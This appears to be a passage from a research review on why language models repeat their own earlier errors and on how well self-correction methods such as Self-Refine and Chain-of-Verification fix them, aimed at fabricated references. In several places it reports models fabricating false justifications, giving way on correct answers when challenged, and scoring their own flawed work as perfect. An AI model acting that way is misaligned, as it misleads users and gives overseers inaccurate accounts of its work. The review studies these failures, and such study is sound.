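In the first well-known study of this kind, the models made the first mistake themselves, so none had to be planted. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and an early version of ChatGPT. A third of the questions were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third about whether twelve listed flights connected two cities.

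Both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. These questions take several steps to work out, but a model chooses its first word in one step of computation, so that word is often a guess. The guess then stays in the context while the model writes a justification for it. For example, when asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 incorrectly said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

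Zhang and colleagues then asked about the justification by itself in a new session, for example whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers call such an error a *snowballed hallucination*, meaning a false statement that a model makes to fit an earlier one but can recognise as false when asked separately.

The recognition figures may be somewhat too high. For the prime numbers, the right answer to every checking question was "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would seem to recognise its errors. GPT-4 may well have had this tendency, since it answered "no" for 75% of the primes when asked whether they were prime.

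Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. The prompt made the models reason before answering, which prevented most of the first mistakes. It didn't help them recover from the mistakes they still made. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 involved a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In a few cases, GPT-4 admitted its first mistake and revised the answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed training models on examples of this, in which a wrong solution is followed by "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then the right solution.

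Asking whether 13 divides 9677 removes the earlier wrong answer from the context, but that question is also easier than whether 9677 is prime. To isolate the influence of the earlier answer, an experimenter has to keep the question the same and change only the history.

### A running sum with wrong answers written in

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a very simple task. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total:

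new total = previous total + number for this word

If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The list stays in the context, so the model doesn't need to remember any facts or plan anything.

A reply counts as correct if it changes the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the model answers 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, the reply −4 counts as correct. Without this rule, one error would make nearly every later reply wrong, and the experiment could not show whether the model had become more likely to make another error.

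Nearly all the models got the first turn right but soon made mistakes. The best of the first group, Qwen3-32B (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba), made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, it completes *t* turns without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per turn, that probability would stay above one half for 68 turns. For it to fall below one half within 15 turns, accuracy can be at most about 95.5% per turn. In the actual runs, accuracy was not constant and was lower in later turns.

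This decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100:

- effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history
- self-conditioning = accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history − accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors

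The histories compared in the second line have the same length, words and next request, so only the errors can explain a difference between them. This allows a comparison of histories B and A with the subject held constant, which HalluHard could not make. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

A simplified calculation shows how such errors could feed on themselves, and how much a correction could gain. Suppose that a model errs on a share *a* of turns after a clean history, and that its error rate rises by *b* times the share of earlier turns that were wrong. In a long conversation, the error rate *e* settles where e = a + b·e, so

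e = a / (1 − b)

With invented values of a = 2% and b = 0.5, the model ends up making errors on 4% of turns. A prompt that removed all influence of past errors would lower this to 2%. To lower it further, the prompt would have to make the model more careful in general.

### Larger models and thinking models

Larger models handled long conversations better. Three models with more than 200 billion weights each, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, and Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning grew with model size. They suggest that this is a side effect of models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is stronger in larger models. A history full of wrong totals also serves as a set of examples, so a model that is good at continuing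 patterns may keep producing wrong totals.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, by contrast, were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewarded correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn more independently. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier totals. The models could do the task without those totals because the conversation still contained every word needed to work out the sum from the start.

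Prompting Google's Gemma 3 models to reason step by step was not enough to stop them from becoming less accurate as the planted errors increased. However, this comparison is less clean because Gemma 3 stopped reasoning if its history contained no reasoning. Sinha and colleagues therefore had to write artificial reasoning into the earlier turns, and there are several ways to insert a mistake into that reasoning.

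### Checking every turn, or deleting the old ones

Sinha and colleagues also tested a self-correction prompt, in which they told the model to check its previous total at each turn, recalculate the whole sum if necessary, and only then add the next number. The Gemma 3 models, again reasoning step by step, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

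The early improvement supports self-correction prompting, because the models received no outside information about their errors. But a running sum is close to the best case for a self-check, since the model has all the information it needs to find the right answer. A model checking a reference it invented lacks that information.

Deleting old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns the researchers kept in Gemma 3 12B's context, the longer the model stayed accurate. Deleting turns removed errors but also shortened the context, which may explain part of the gain.

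The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Most conversations have no such summary. If a user deletes the first half of a discussion about medical papers, the model also loses the original question, any correct sources it found and the user's objections to the false ones. It may then offer the same false paper again, because nothing in the context marks it as false. Deletion can remove the harm done by an earlier fabrication, but it doesn't address what caused the first one.

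Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based game. They acknowledge that these estimates are rough. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it has no better idea, in which case deleting the first failure would not help.

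### The same wrong answer, up to ten times

In the running-sum task, the planted errors are answers to earlier questions, and copying one would almost never be right. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, instead planted wrong answers to the same question the model then had to answer. The user asks a question, the history shows the model giving a wrong answer, and the user asks again without comment. The researchers repeated this exchange up to ten times before letting the model reply. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer. They call the resulting tendency to repeat mistakes and settle on a narrow set of answers "pigeonholing".

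The 43 mathematics problems were about the positions and intersections of shapes, and each model tried each problem 50 times. The planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake.

| Correct answers | No planted error | Two planted as the model's own | One suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

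Nam and colleagues report that when the errors appear as the model's own, accuracy falls by an average of 37% relative to each model's starting accuracy. In percentage points, the average loss is about 20, with individual losses ranging from 5 for Sonnet 4.6 to 29 for GPT-4.1.

In coding, five planted wrong programs reduced accuracy by an average of 36%, and a wrong program suggested by the user reduced it by 45%. These losses are also relative. The problems were unusually hard because the researchers chose, for each model, 50 that it had failed on its first attempt. We therefore can't tell from these results how much a planted error would harm a model on problems it usually solves.

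Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model and still lost 27 points in mathematics, so thinking does not remove the effect of earlier errors in every setting. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini's thinking to 2,048 tokens, while Sinha and colleagues allowed the Qwen3 models up to 32,000 tokens per turn. Nam and colleagues' planted answers were also harder to reject, because they answered the current question and usually matched a mistake that Gemini tended to make anyway. A model may learn to ignore earlier arithmetic errors and still accept a plausible answer to the current question.

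### How much of the harm is copying

Nam and colleagues also tested seven small open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model unaffected by it would match it in one third of its wrong answers, whichever wrong options it tended to choose. The actual shares were much higher.

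| Planted as the model's own | Wrong answers identical to the planted one |
|---|---|
| Twice | 45–87% |
| Five times | 65–94% |
| Ten times | 75–99% |

One of these models, Qwen3-4B, got 40.9% of the questions right with no planted error, 22.2% after one and 15.2% after five. With its repeat rate of 90%, the last figure suggests that it gave the planted answer about 77% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. Its other wrong answers fell from an expected 39% to about 8%, so exact repeats accounted for nearly all the harm in this test.

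That should make the harm easier to undo. If a model is mostly copying one wrong option, telling it that the option is wrong might stop it, and even a guess among the other three would be right a third of the time. This doesn't apply to invented references, because the model isn't choosing among four options. The repeat rate on GPQA can't be compared directly with the 3–20% that Fan and colleagues found for false references, because their figure is a share of early errors rather than later ones.

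Difficulty also seems to matter. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 95.2% after five planted errors. Nam and colleagues argue that a model's initial competence offers little protection, because its accuracy on each problem with planted errors correlated only weakly with its accuracy without them. Their argument fits GPT-4.1 in mathematics, where the correlation was 0.13, better than it fits Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). Gemini mostly continued to solve the problems it had solved reliably without planted errors.

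Planted answers also made the models more consistent. The researchers asked 50 of the GPQA questions 50 times each and measured the spread of the answers in bits of entropy, where 0 means all answers were the same and 2 means an even split among the four options. For Qwen3-4B, entropy fell from 0.78 with no planted answer to 0.07 after five wrong ones. Correct planted answers reduced the spread similarly, so the models were following the history whether or not it was true.

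To catch fabrications, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This works because invented answers tend to vary. But once a false answer is in the context, the model may copy it both times, so the two answers agree. Asking in separate, fresh conversations avoids this problem.

The models also followed their supposed earlier answers on matters of opinion. Nam and colleagues asked them to take a side on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees. Without any planted view, Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual side in 4% of its answers. That rose to 40% when the history showed it taking the opposite side, and to 25% when the user took the opposite side. The same model lost only 5 points in mathematics, possibly because it could work out the answers again, whereas an opinion question gives it no way to work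 out its original side. If so, models may respond to invented references more as they do to planted opinions than to planted mathematical errors, because they can't work out by reasoning whether a paper exists.

All of these conversations are artificial. A real user who gets a wrong answer rarely asks the same question five more times without complaining, and a model might interpret the repetition as a request for the same reply. The experiments show how strong the influence of a false answer can be when nobody objects to it, but not how much of that influence would remain after an objection or an apology.

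### Training on planted errors

Nam and colleagues tried to remove the effect by training three of the small models on questions with wrong answers already in the context. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, and rewarded each correct answer. For comparison, they trained the same models the same way without planted errors. Training with errors raised accuracy over the ordinary training by an average of 43% when the history contained mistakes attributed to the model, and by 60% when the user suggested a mistake.

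Results vary widely around these averages. The table shows accuracy with three planted errors, next to the untrained model's accuracy without any. ToMBench tests reasoning about what people believe and feel, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Model and test | Untrained, no planted errors | Untrained, three errors | Ordinary training, three errors | Training with errors, three errors |
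|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC | 85.7% | 55.4% | 70.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ToMBench | 57.5% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GPQA | 13.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 40.9% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 45.1% | 16.9% | 15.6% | 16.9% |

The models did well on ARC and ToMBench, the two sets the training questions came from. The gains on social reasoning also carried over to other tests. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost none of what they had lost on the harder academic questions.

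Gemma's 33.8% on GPQA may not reflect an ability to judge answers, because a model could get about that score by ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three. The answers planted in training were always wrong, so a model could learn to avoid them without learning to judge them. Such a model would also reject a correct answer from earlier in the conversation. Testing the trained models with correct planted answers would show whether they do this.

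The training was less useful when the mistakes were the models' own. Nam and colleagues let each model attempt a question three times, with its earlier attempts in the context and no feedback. On GPQA, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% over three attempts both with the error training and with no training. Gemma 2 2B did benefit, scoring 35% after the error training compared with 27% after ordinary training.

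Nam and colleagues explain that resisting a planted error and correcting one's own are different skills. A planted error can mislead a model about a question it would otherwise get right, and training can teach it to keep its original answer. When the error is the model's own, it often has no better answer to return to. This is usually the case with fabricated references, so teaching a model to ignore its earlier errors would not by itself give it a real paper to cite. An earlier method, from 2024, used reinforcement learning to teach self-correction directly, by rewarding the model for improving on its first attempt.

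### From wrong answers to invented sources

Most of these experiments measure wrong answers to questions with a known right answer, and an error such as a faulty sum is not a fabrication. The errors closest to fabrication are in Zhang and colleagues' questions about senators. In one reply, GPT-4 stated that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. When asked separately, it correctly said that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

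GPT-4 was worse at recognising these invented biographies than its other errors. It rejected 74% of its false claims about senators, compared with 93% of its false factors and 94% of its non-existent flights. It could check a factor by calculating and a flight by reading the list, but it had to check a senator's education from memory. For example, GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a senator who attended Dartmouth College, which he never did. When it was asked in a new session whether Smith had studied there, it said yes and added that he had graduated in 1917. The check produced this new fabrication even though the earlier error was no longer in the context.

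Models may recognize invented papers as errors even less often, since they may have learned nothing that contradicts the title. That would limit the benefit of both deleting the history and asking the model to check itself.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) brings the planted-error method closer to fabrication by using conversations about images. At the third of five turns, the conversation splits into a true version and one that mentions an object the picture does not contain. The fourth question refers to the missing object only as "it" or "they", so the model's answer has to follow either the picture or the conversation. The fifth question requires an inference about the object, such as a cause or a comparison. Like the running sum, this design compares true and false histories. But the model can still check the picture, while a model that has invented a reference usually has no comparable source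 to check.

None of these experiments adds an acknowledgement to the history, so none measures the difference between histories C and B. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that a model can receive the right evidence, acknowledge it, and still give an answer shaped by the interpretation it should have dropped, so the difference may not be large.

Repeated requests for self-criticism don't necessarily help either. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to review and improve their own answers ten times in a row. The amount of text they changed fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, but their accuracy on arithmetic and coding tasks stayed the same or declined slightly. One outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, increased the amount of change by 28%. But more change does not mean fewer errors, and new information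 would probably change the text anyway. The accuracy figures are better evidence, though they cover arithmetic and coding rather than fabrication.

DeVilling's post *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* announces a companion study, *Recursive Confabulation*, that is closer to this report's question. DeVilling's profile on the forum LessWrong lists the study among his works. According to the post, models in longer conversations sometimes reuse their own fabrications as evidence, and some prompts that ask for reasoning make this worse. Outside checks reportedly help, but more with some models than with others. The post gives no figures, so we can't tell how often models reused fabrications as evidence or how much the prompts worsened the problem.

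## Self-Refine: a model criticises and rewrites its own answer

DeVilling's ten rounds of reviewing and improving are a simplified version of an older method. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, without extra training or outside information. They reported large gains, and much of the later research is about where those gains came from.

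For a request *x* and a model *M*, the method has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the request: y₀ = M(x).
2. **Feedback.** The same model reads the request and its latest answer, and criticises the answer: fₜ = M(x, yₜ).
3. **Stopping rule.** If the feedback signals that the answer is good enough, or the loop has reached its limit of four rounds, yₜ is the final answer.
4. **Revision.** Otherwise, the model writes a new answer with all the earlier answers and feedback in its context: yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ). The loop then returns to step 2.

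Each step has its own prompt with worked examples. The examples of feedback describe a specific fault and suggest a fix. One draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The feedback is that this is slow and that the program could use the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision does. Specific feedback made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

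Madaan and colleagues kept the old drafts in the context so that the model could learn not to repeat its mistakes. The experiments with planted errors suggest that this could instead make the model more likely to repeat an error that the feedback misses, because the draft stays in the context as an uncorrected example.

### Large gains in style, almost none in mathematics

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. These are the scores for GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them:

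| Task | Without Self-Refine | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that uses 20–30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym for a title | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The last two rows and the word task use automatic measures, such as the share of problems solved. The other scores are based on preferences. The researchers compared pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced each one, and they also used GPT-4 as a judge. The two dialogue scores add up to 100, so they are probably the shares of direct comparisons that each method won. If so, the refined reply won about three times in four, but that share doesn't measure how much better it was.

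None of the seven tasks measures fabrication. The judges chose the output that better fitted the instructions and were not asked to check facts, so a preferred answer may even contain more fabrication. In one dialogue, the model criticises its reply for giving no information about table tennis, then adds some in the revision. The added remarks are harmless, but the same kind of feedback on an obscure subject would push a model to invent facts.

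Self-Refine barely improved scores in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Madaan and colleagues then used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revision. This raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.8 points but ChatGPT's by only 1.4, so the models often failed to fix answers that were known to be wrong. The researchers also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. In 61% of them the feedback suggested the wrong fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model revised its answer badly.

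### What happened without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined this weakness in more detail. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, answered from memory).

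| Correct answers | At first | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

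Intrinsic self-correction never improved on the first answer. The worst result was GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, probably in large part because the prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often plausible, so a model looking for a fault can easily switch to another option. The HotpotQA results are less certain because the test has only 100 questions.

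In the last column, the experimenters used the answer key to stop as soon as the answer was right, as in RCI. With this method, guessing can raise the score on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, two more attempts would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the reported 89.7%.

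Extra attempts can also help without any criticism. In *self-consistency*, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT read and criticised one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. The comparison did not include Self-Refine, but any method that uses several responses should have to beat a vote among the same number. Voting is harder to apply to open requests such as "recommend some papers", where two good answers may have nothing in common.

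### How both papers can be right

Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues found a small loss. Self-Refine did best where the request and the draft contained everything needed to find a fault. For example, a model can find that a required word is missing by comparing the text with the list of required words, without any outside knowledge.

But part of that gain came from a weak first prompt. On the word task, the original prompt did not clearly require *all* the words, and the feedback step did. Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt and scored 81.8 with a single request to the model, compared with the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after Self-Refine. Applying the self-correction step to these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

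Huang and colleagues limited their negative conclusion to reasoning and accepted that models can revise the style or safety of a response. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues name three conditions under which self-correction has worked:

- The model receives reliable external feedback, for example from a program that runs its code.
- Developers have trained the model to correct answers, often on more than 100,000 examples.
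- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with the word task or a list whose items the model can check one by one.

An ordinary request to "check your references" doesn't meet the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on the model's training. It meets the third only if the model checks each reference separately and knows something about each paper.

### The case for a neutral prompt

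Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that Huang and colleagues got poor results partly because of how they worded their prompts. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass is likely to be in a field. When told to find problems with this answer, it outputs that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". When told to verify the answer, with no hint of a fault, it keeps "field".

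The other condition they propose is zero *temperature*. Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. Suppose that a model at temperature 1 would judge its answer correct with probability α. At temperature *T*, that probability becomes

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1−α)^(1/T))

If α is 0.7, the model gives its less likely judgement 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near zero. Lowering the temperature helps if the more likely judgement is correct. If the model is more likely to accept an invented reference than to reject it, it will accept the reference every time at temperature zero.

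Liu and colleagues compared three prompts on six sets of questions, all at a temperature of zero. The table shows the share of correct answers across all the questions.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The third prompt, which asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, lowered accuracy for three of the four models. Wording matters, but mostly because a good prompt avoids this loss, as even the best one raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Temperature can't explain the whole dispute either, because Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both became less accurate.

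Some of the gain may come from giving the model more room to reason. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it first answered without explaining its reasoning. A review in which it gave reasons before its verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when told to reason from the start. A review in which it gave the verdict first lowered the score to 74.77%. As in the snowballing experiments with prime numbers, a model that gives its verdict first tends to justify it afterwards.

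GPT-3.5 gained most on HotpotQA, rising from 31% to 47%. This is encouraging for factual errors only if the model answered from memory, which is unclear. GPT-4 started at 88% on this test, compared with 49% in the study by Huang and colleagues, so the two versions of the test must have differed, perhaps in the scoring or in whether the models could read source text. The test also has few questions, and GPT-4 gained only one point on it.

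### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Later evidence on factual questions is less favourable, even with a mild prompt at zero temperature. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

The last column of the table is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.

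| Model | Right at first | Right after the question | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | about 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | about 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | about 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | about 67% |

GPT-4o was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so it had some ability to tell them apart. It still became less accurate because it had far more right answers to lose. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of those that the model overturns, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then accuracy changes by

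(1 − a)c − ar

Revision therefore helps only if c/r is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4o, c/r was about 2.6, below the 5.3 threshold. Llama 3.1 8B changed right and wrong answers at similar rates.

The formula also shows why these losses may not carry over to references. In the 2023 count that Emsley cites, only 7% of ChatGPT's references were both real and accurate. With so few good references to lose, revision would help even if the model's chance of repairing a flawed reference were only a tenth of its chance of spoiling a good one. But the model would also repair a far smaller share of flawed references than of wrong yes-or-no answers, because a wrong "yes" can only change to a right "no", while an invented paper can change to any number of other invented papers.

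To investigate why models changed their answers, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how strongly Llama models favoured the right answer at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." had very similar effects, so a question that seems neutral to the user may work much like an objection. Over ten rounds of the same question, GPT-3.5-turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times.

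One remedy was to repeat the original question after "Are you sure?", so that the prompt did not end with the challenge. GPT-4o then overturned 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and its final accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.6%. The repetition prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but the final answers were still half a percentage point less accurate than the first ones.

### More rounds of criticism

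In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of revision depends on the form of the answer. They gave six small and medium-sized models the same questions as multiple choice and as open questions, and asked the models to review their earlier answers for up to five rounds. With multiple choice, the models seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong. With open questions, they corrected many errors in the first one or two rounds, but in later rounds they replaced a growing number of right answers with wrong ones.

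One of the two tests, TinyTruthfulQA, uses factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Early revisions often replaced a misconception with the truth. This is the most hopeful result in this section for factual errors, and it favours one or two rounds of checking over five. But a model that repeats a popular myth has often been trained on the correct fact too, so it can recover that fact when it checks its answer. This is seldom possible when the model has invented a paper.

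The stopping rule in Self-Refine depends on the model's opinion of its own work, which can become less reliable as the loop goes on. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined *self-bias* as the average difference between the score a model gives its output and the output's true score:

self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

They tested it on translation, mathematics and writing with required words. For translation, a score of 0 meant no errors and −25 was the worst possible. The model accepted a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score than the old one. A graduate student's ratings of translations from Yoruba, a West African language, gave these results:

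| Self-bias in points | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

In one example, the correct translation describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 instead described four rats that had developed diabetes, and scored its translation −11, the same as the human score. Over two revisions, it changed little more than the opening words and the verb after the quotation. The translation still described diabetic rats and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0, the score for a perfect translation.

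The acceptance rule helps to explain the growth. It accepts any revision with a higher score, whether the revision is better or the model has failed to detect its faults. Undetected errors therefore accumulate with repeated selection. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect without any rewriting when they had small models choose the best of a growing number of translations. As the number rose from 1 to 32, the self-bias of a small Llama 2 model rose from 8.75 to 20.9 points.

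*Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes Liangming Pan, one of the researchers, as saying that self-bias "becomes stronger and stronger" with more rounds. The texts became more fluent, but the translations were no more accurate. For someone checking references, a smoother answer and a more confident verdict could both make an unchanged error harder to notice. Self-bias was smaller in the largest Llama 2 model than in the smaller ones, and accurate outside feedback reduced it.

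DeVilling similarly reports that the models in his "Mirror Loop" experiment kept rewording their answers after the content had stopped changing. His evidence for the continued rewording is thin, because it rests on his own reading of a tenth of the 144 sequences. His main measure, edit distance, counts changes in the text itself, so its 55% fall means that the wording changed less too. The share of new three-word phrases also fell to nearly zero by the sixth or seventh round. Edit distance fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku but only 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

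The prompt probably contributed to the result, since it instructed the models to improve their answers without adding new information. More importantly, accuracy did not improve, which agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues.

### From reasoning errors to invented facts

None of these studies counts invented references. Their tests differ in what a model needs in order to notice an error:

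| Kind of test | Examples | What reveals an error |
|---|---|---|
| Style and stated requirements | Most of the tasks in Self-Refine | The request and the draft |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, arithmetic and code | Working through the problem again |
| Facts from memory | HotpotQA as Huang and colleagues used it, the yes-or-no questions, TinyTruthfulQA | Knowledge stored in the weights |
| Invented references | None | Knowledge of the literature, or a search |

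The results on reasoning are relevant to fabrication mainly because of the feedback step. The models approved wrong solutions to mathematics problems, even though such a problem contains all the information needed to find a mistake. We should expect their unaided criticism of references to be even less reliable. The results on remembered facts support this expectation, apart from the early gains on misconceptions.

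One reason to expect better results with references is that most of these tests give no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer. A self-check that removed half of the invented papers from a reading list would be useful even if it put nothing in their place. The same scoring also misses the harm done when a model swaps one wrong answer for another. Its accuracy stays the same, but a user who asked for references has now received two fabrications.

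These experiments also end with the revised answer, so they can't show whether a round of self-criticism makes the model less likely to fabricate in its next answer. Their most useful lesson for checking references is that the model should have a specific claim to examine and as little as possible to push it towards defending or abandoning the draft. Chain-of-Verification tries to do this by turning the draft's claims into separate questions.

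## Chain-of-Verification: checking claims apart from the draft

A chatbot that lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York may still answer "Chicago", correctly, when a user asks where she was born. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this difference. A single model carries out four steps without a search engine:

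1. It drafts an answer to the request.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, using the answers.

These verification questions ask only for facts, not for the model's opinion of a whole draft, as Self-Refine does. The variants of Chain-of-Verification differ mainly in what the model can read during the third step.

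| Variant | What the model reads when it answers a question |
|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, the questions and its earlier answers |
| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft |
| Factored | One question at a time, and nothing else from the conversation |
| Factor and revise | The same as factored, with an extra step that compares each answer with the draft |

### One list, checked with and without the draft

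Suppose the draft names Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York. Bloomberg was born in Boston. In the joint variant, the question "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" follows a text that has already put his birth in New York. The model may copy that answer, and the error then passes the check. The experiments with planted errors measured this tendency. Labeling a text as the model's own can strengthen it. In *Who Flips?* (2026), a counterargument changed models' answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed it to the model.

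In the factored variant, the model sees only the question about Bloomberg's birthplace, so it cannot copy from the draft. If it answers "Boston", the fourth step can detect the conflict and remove him. In the published example, the model removes Clinton and Bloomberg from the list and keeps Trump, who was born in Queens.

The wording of the questions also matters. ChatGPT gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's date of birth as 29 July 1957 when asked for it, but answered "yes" when asked whether he was born on 27 July. A yes-or-no question puts the doubtful claim back into the context, which the factored variant is meant to avoid.

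### What the checks removed

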